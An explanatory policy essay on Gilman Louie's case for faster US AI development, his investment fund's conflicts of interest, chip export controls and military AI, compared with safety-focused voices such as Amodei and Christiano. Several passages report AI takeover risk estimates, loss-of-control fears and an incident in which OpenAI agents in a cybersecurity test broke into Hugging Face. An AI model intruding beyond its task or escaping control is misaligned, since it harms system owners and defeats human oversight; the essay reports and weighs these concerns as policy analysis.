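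OODA Loop's *America's Frontier Fund and the Quad Investor Network* describes the organization as a for-profit investment fund inside a non-profit. The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2022) wrote in favor of it in *National Industrial Policy* a month after the CHIPS Act passed, arguing that government and private capital still had work to do.

The fund's current size is unconfirmed. In March 2023 Louie called it a $500 million fund but said he was still setting it up. YesPress reports that in 2025 it was raising $315 million, with $140 million from private investors and $175 million in government-guaranteed loans. The loan figure is plausible because it is the most a fund can borrow under the program, according to the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2024). But the agency's announcement does not establish that Louie's fund received a loan.

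If the YesPress figures are right, more than half the money would depend on a federal guarantee. Private investors would keep most of any profit, but taxpayers would cover much of the loss if the fund failed to repay. Even $500 million would pay for only 2 percent of the factory Louie described, so the fund can support suppliers and young companies but cannot return chipmaking to the United States by itself.

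### Who gains from rivalry with China

Critics objected to the fund before it had made its investments public. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2022) warned that insiders could steer public money toward companies they owned. The watchdog group was most concerned about Schmidt, who had invested in AI and microelectronics, two of the fund's first areas of interest. It also pointed to In-Q-Tel, where nearly half the trustees had financial ties to companies the firm backed, according to a 2016 Wall Street Journal report.

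The fund's leaders replied that Schmidt, the investor Peter Thiel and other donors had given money to the non-profit, not to the investment fund. Derrick Broze reports in *America's Frontier Fund* that they also told the news site Vox that Schmidt was not on the board. An earlier draft press release had listed him as a director. If the replies are accurate, the donors do not profit from the fund through those gifts, but they could still gain if its work raised the value of other companies they own.

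The Tech Transparency Project found that in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission, his foundation put $17 million into a fund that fed into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese firm with many AI investments. He stood to gain from China's success in AI as well as from American spending to match it.

The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (February 2023) reported that a man representing the fund at a finance event had said some of its investments would rise tenfold overnight if "the China-Taiwan situation happens". Jack Poulson, who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, published the audio. The man said the fund looked for "choke points", small but essential parts that might come only from China. Louie was then advising President Biden on intelligence and the State Department on foreign policy. The fund did not respond to The Intercept's request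 for comment.

Louie had a conflict of interest, because he was advising officials about China while running a fund that would be worth more if relations got worse. The remark does not show that anyone at the fund wants a war, though. Louie had said the year before that a war over Taiwan would be "a really bad day for everybody". An alternative supplier is valuable to both the country and investors because Chinese supplies might stop.

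### Chips and export controls

Louie called for a national microelectronics strategy in *Episode 41* of Eye on AI and for diplomats who understood technology in his second interview on the show, according to the published descriptions of the two interviews. The transcript of his May 2021 Brookings Institution webinar includes his own remarks on chips.

He said there that the United States was two generations ahead in chip design but relied on factories in Taiwan, 110 miles from Chinese missiles. He wanted the White House to lead a national strategy, and he called the $35 billion the commission had requested for chips a "downpayment". In the 2023 talk he also said that a shortage of older chips had stopped production of Ford trucks, and that China could drive out foreign makers of these chips by cutting prices, as he thought it had done with solar panels.

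He also said that "compute is the thing that matters most" in AI, at least for the current generation. Experts had once expected the country with the most data to win, which seemed to favor China. Because compute depends on chips, he supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, as part of a policy of "small yards and high fences", or protecting a few technologies strictly. He thought basic science should stay open while governments protect some of its applications. He drew that distinction more clearly than he did before Congress, though it is harder to apply in AI, where a published method can become a product within months.

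Louie illustrated the importance of chips with a story that people in Eastern Europe were buying washing machines and removing the chips for use in weapons. The story also shows how hard export controls are to enforce. Despite the controls, smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, and those chips, unlike the ones in washing machines, can train large AI models.

### AI in war and the Pentagon

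Louie's WBUR interview on the ethics of AI in war survives only as audio. An On Point broadcast used part of it. According to NPR Illinois' *Understanding The AI Warfare And Its Implications* (2021), it was Defense One journalist Patrick Tucker, not Louie, who warned in that broadcast that people should worry less about evil AI than about AI that is "fast and stupid".

Louie made a similar point in the Moonshots interview, saying the war in Ukraine had shown that "dumber is deadly" because less capable systems cause more casualties. This is a reasonable argument about a single strike, since a weapon that identifies its target correctly is less likely to hit a bystander. But better AI does not necessarily make a whole war less deadly, because commanders may order many more strikes if accurate ones become cheap and quick.

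Louie was proud that the Defense Department had been the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for military AI. One principle, traceability, requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of how a system works. But he also told Diamandis that explainable AI was "kind of like Clean Coal", because nobody can say exactly why a neural network reached a decision. He thought developers could make the systems more transparent, but did not say how transparent a weapon would need to be.

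At Brookings he gave a political reason to prefer American military AI. He said the US armed forces let officers and enlisted troops make their own decisions and AI could help them do so, whereas rivals would use it to control their forces from the center. That difference depends more on how a military chooses to command than on the technology, since an American general could use the same tools to supervise every squad.

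In December 2024 Louie discussed his worries about the country's defenses with The Cipher Brief, on a page headed "The Case for Overhauling the Department of Defense". Without a transcript, it is unclear which reforms he proposed. His closest remarks on the subject came in 2022, when he told The Record that American cyber forces had excellent technology that did not "mesh together particularly well". He expected cyberattacks to move too fast for human analysts, as he had also told Congress, and thought the side with better connected systems would win.

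## How does Louie's case compare with that of safety-focused voices?

Louie thinks a moratorium on AI cannot work and that the United States should develop the technology faster. Safety-focused people mostly want developers to slow down, because they doubt that companies can control the systems they are about to build. But both sides want several of the same measures, including chip controls and better protection against theft.

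Louie and the safety-focused people discussed here do not appear to have responded to each other in public, so these comparisons are inferences from separate statements. He gave his views on a moratorium in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the safety-focused statements date from late 2026.

### His argument against a moratorium

In his Moonshots interview with Diamandis, Louie described a phone call from someone he would not name. The caller wanted a moratorium "until we figure this thing out", and compared AI to a nine-year-old who says stupid things but could also help someone build weapons. Louie's case against this had four steps:

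1. The code is already public, so a moratorium would not work.
2. If a nine-year-old throws food, you don't kill her. You train her and give her rules, and people should do the same with AI.
3. The dangerous period falls between the nine-year-old and the adult, so developers should "move faster not slower".
4. Governments should outlaw particular dangers, such as using AI to design a deadly toxin, and companies should regulate themselves before governments do it for them.

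Louie made this case before the Future of Life Institute released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk, so he was not replying to it. Abundance360's *Member Program* (2023) lists his appearance on March 20. The letter is dated March 22, and Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune a week later.

### Public code and large training runs

The first step in Louie's argument is right about models that companies have already released. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no government can get every copy back.

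The letter's signatories made a narrower request, that all labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said this was not a pause on AI development in general. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights. Anyone could read published code, but training a stronger model also took thousands of advanced chips and, by OpenAI's account, more than $100 million. Because few companies had those resources, large training runs are much easier to limit than copies of software. Louie said later that year that compute matters most in AI. His caller may have wanted to stop all AI development, and if so his answer was fair, but it does not refute the letter's proposal.

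One signatory, Emad Mostaque, shows that the two ideas are compatible. His company, Stability AI, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. He spoke at the same event as Louie on the same afternoon and signed the letter within days.

The interview also touched on two precedents from biology. One was stem cell research, which states, private donors and foreign laboratories carried on after President George W. Bush restricted federal funding in 2001. Diamandis raised the other, the Asilomar conference on gene splicing, as an example of scientists regulating themselves. That episode began with a moratorium in 1974, when leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. Researchers generally did so until the conference agreed on safety rules the next year. So a moratorium can hold, although the biologists were a small group with little money at stake.

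The case for a limit today depends partly on how close the followers are. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

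If American companies alone stopped, then, a Chinese developer might match their public models within months. This is a better argument for Louie's conclusion than the one he gave. However, the gap might close more slowly than these figures suggest, because some of the followers' progress comes from copying, and they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped releasing better models. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told senators that Chinese labs use distillation on a large scale, sending many questions to a powerful model and training their own models on its answers.

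### Raising AI like a child

The comparison with killing a child does not fit a pause on training, because a pause would leave existing models running and only delay the next one. Safety-focused people also want to train AI to behave well, but they doubt that developers know how.

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president could not stop them. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of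 neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10 percent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers did not slow down. Both figures are one expert's judgments. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Louie's comparison assumes a parent who stays stronger than the child for years and can correct mistakes, while Christiano fears that developers will lose that position quickly.

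Louie's third step depends on AI becoming safer as it becomes more capable. That is partly true, since better systems make fewer simple mistakes, and Louie was thinking of weapons that hit the wrong target. But a more capable system can also pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet. If he is right, hurrying through AI's adolescence makes that period more dangerous.

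Amodei nevertheless agrees with Louie in rejecting the pause proposed in 2023, though for a different reason. Louie said a moratorium could not be enforced. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide plenty of useful evidence about what goes wrong, so that reason no longer applies. It was also incomplete in 2023, since the letter's signatories wanted time to set up regulators and outside audits as well as to do research.

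Louie did not discuss loss of control in the interview. He said that governments find generative AI frightening because people cannot necessarily control its outputs, but his example was a Chinese chatbot departing from the party line. Nobody asked him about loss of control, so his silence does not mean he rejects the risk. Even Amodei, who had worried about AI safety for years, only recently decided that developers must slow down.

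### Pace, rules and China

In a recent example of race framing, former National Security Council official David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the United States "must win the AI race with China". The table compares his position and Louie's with those of Amodei and Christiano.

| Question | Louie, 2021–2023 | Feith, June 2026 | Amodei, autumn 2026 | Christiano, November 2026 |
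|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | The world builds on Chinese AI | China gains the computing power to catch up and exports authoritarian systems | Loss of control and misuse, but also authoritarian states building AI first | AI takeover |
| How fast should developers go? | Faster | Fast enough to win | More slowly, without stopping | Halt work on better algorithms until labs are secure |
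| What should government require? | Bans on specific dangers, with self-regulation by companies | Stricter export controls, with light regulation at home | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside labs and speed limits | His call for a halt was to the labs themselves |
| Can China be a partner? | A competitor that also needs to make its AI smarter | An adversary | Yes on safety, while chip controls stay in place | A likely thief of American models |

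Feith takes dangerous capabilities seriously. He described Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks and expected similar shocks in biology. His remedy is to keep such technology away from China, which would not help if an American company lost control of its own system.

Christiano wants a more drastic step than Amodei does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano as saying that labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now". Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips, so limits on hardware alone would not stop progress.

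On regulation, Louie told Diamandis that Europe's first reaction was to regulate, America's was to sue and China's was to worry about the party line, and that "all three are wrong". He also said that the public should demand that the government provide frameworks for using AI. He may have explained what he wanted on In AI We Trust?, but the episode notes, EqualAI's *Gilman Louie (America’s Frontier Fund, CEO of In-Q-Tel, NSCAI Comm’r)*, list only his topics: the government's role in regulating AI, funding it and bringing people together, and the problems of a "click economy".

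Amodei would combine two of the reactions that Louie dismissed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace of development overall. The evaluators would have employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors do. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants companies that follow the law to remain open to lawsuits.

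Amodei has started with voluntary measures, including delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the company was considering slowing down. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be policing itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies equally to Louie's appeal for self-regulation. Louie also has money at stake through his fund, as Amodei does through his company.

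### Would a rival stop too?

The most common objection to any proposed limit is that China would carry on, and Amodei largely accepts it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

People who favor limits answer that the limits could be mutual and verified. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate first and then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Evaluators inside each lab would check that companies kept their promises. The large data centers used for training are also hard to hide, and inspectors could in principle count their chips.

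Feith's evidence shows how difficult that counting would be. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. A ban on algorithm research would be even harder to enforce, because researchers can test many ideas without a huge data center. Beijing would also have to let foreigners into its labs, and it has given no sign that it would.

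Christiano's proposal needs less trust at the start. He wants labs to secure their models and research secrets before they build anything much more powerful. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system partway through its development, and American labs would not dare to slow down even if their own models were going wrong. Louie also worries about Chinese theft, but he wants to prevent it to protect the American lead, while Christiano wants better security because it would make it possible to give up some of that lead.

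Diplomats have made a small start. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to discuss a slower pace at their September talks. That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI emergencies. On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for more, saying rivals could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation". Pearl's *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China* (2026) noted that disputes over chips had probably overshadowed AI diplomacy in November and that it was unclear whether the leaders' latest meeting had achieved anything.

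A hotline would help two governments manage an accident, but would not limit what either builds. Metreweli's speech is still relevant because she belongs to the same intelligence world as Louie and sees shared danger as a reason to talk to China. Louie's own remarks are compatible with this view. He told Diamandis that "even our competitor nations" need to make AI smarter, and that he took a group to China every year until relations worsened.

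### Doubts about a single race

Some critics think both sides argue about a race that nobody has defined. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work, will win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, it is not clear that the United States would still control it.

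That last question is hard for anyone who holds the strongest version of the race framing. It is easier for Louie, who described AI as a game without an end, but he would still need to explain why moving faster is worth the added risk if no lead is final.

Feith replies that computing power will probably decide the contest. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Yet the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation may explain much of why the gap in models is so small, as Feith would argue. Another possible explanation is that an advantage in chips produces only a short lead in models. Chips would still matter after China caught up, because a country needs them to run a model for millions of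 users as well as to train it.

Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, makes a related argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says people should ask where China would be without export controls, and thinks the race would be much tighter. This is reasonable, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so a narrow gap does not prove that they have worked or failed.

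### Where the two sides agree

Export controls are the clearest point of agreement. Amodei supports three bills that Feith also recommended to the Senate: the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit exports of the most capable chips; the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers help detect smuggling. Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control. Anthropic, whose founders worried about safety, has adopted much of the framing of AI as a race. It has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms, which is close to Louie's argument about values.

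Both sides also want better testing, though for different reasons. The NSCAI wanted reliable systems that military leaders would be willing to use, while Amodei wants tests that could give a company reason to hold a model back. The same laboratory could run both kinds of tests, but only Amodei's require someone with the authority to withhold a model.

Human control of nuclear weapons is the most specific aim Louie shares with safety-focused voices. He and the other commissioners proposed that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize a nuclear launch, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. This goes further than his position on other autonomous weapons, which was that commanders should answer for their use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two rivals accepted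 the same limit on AI while competing over almost everything else, though their statement is not a treaty and neither government can inspect the other's launch systems.
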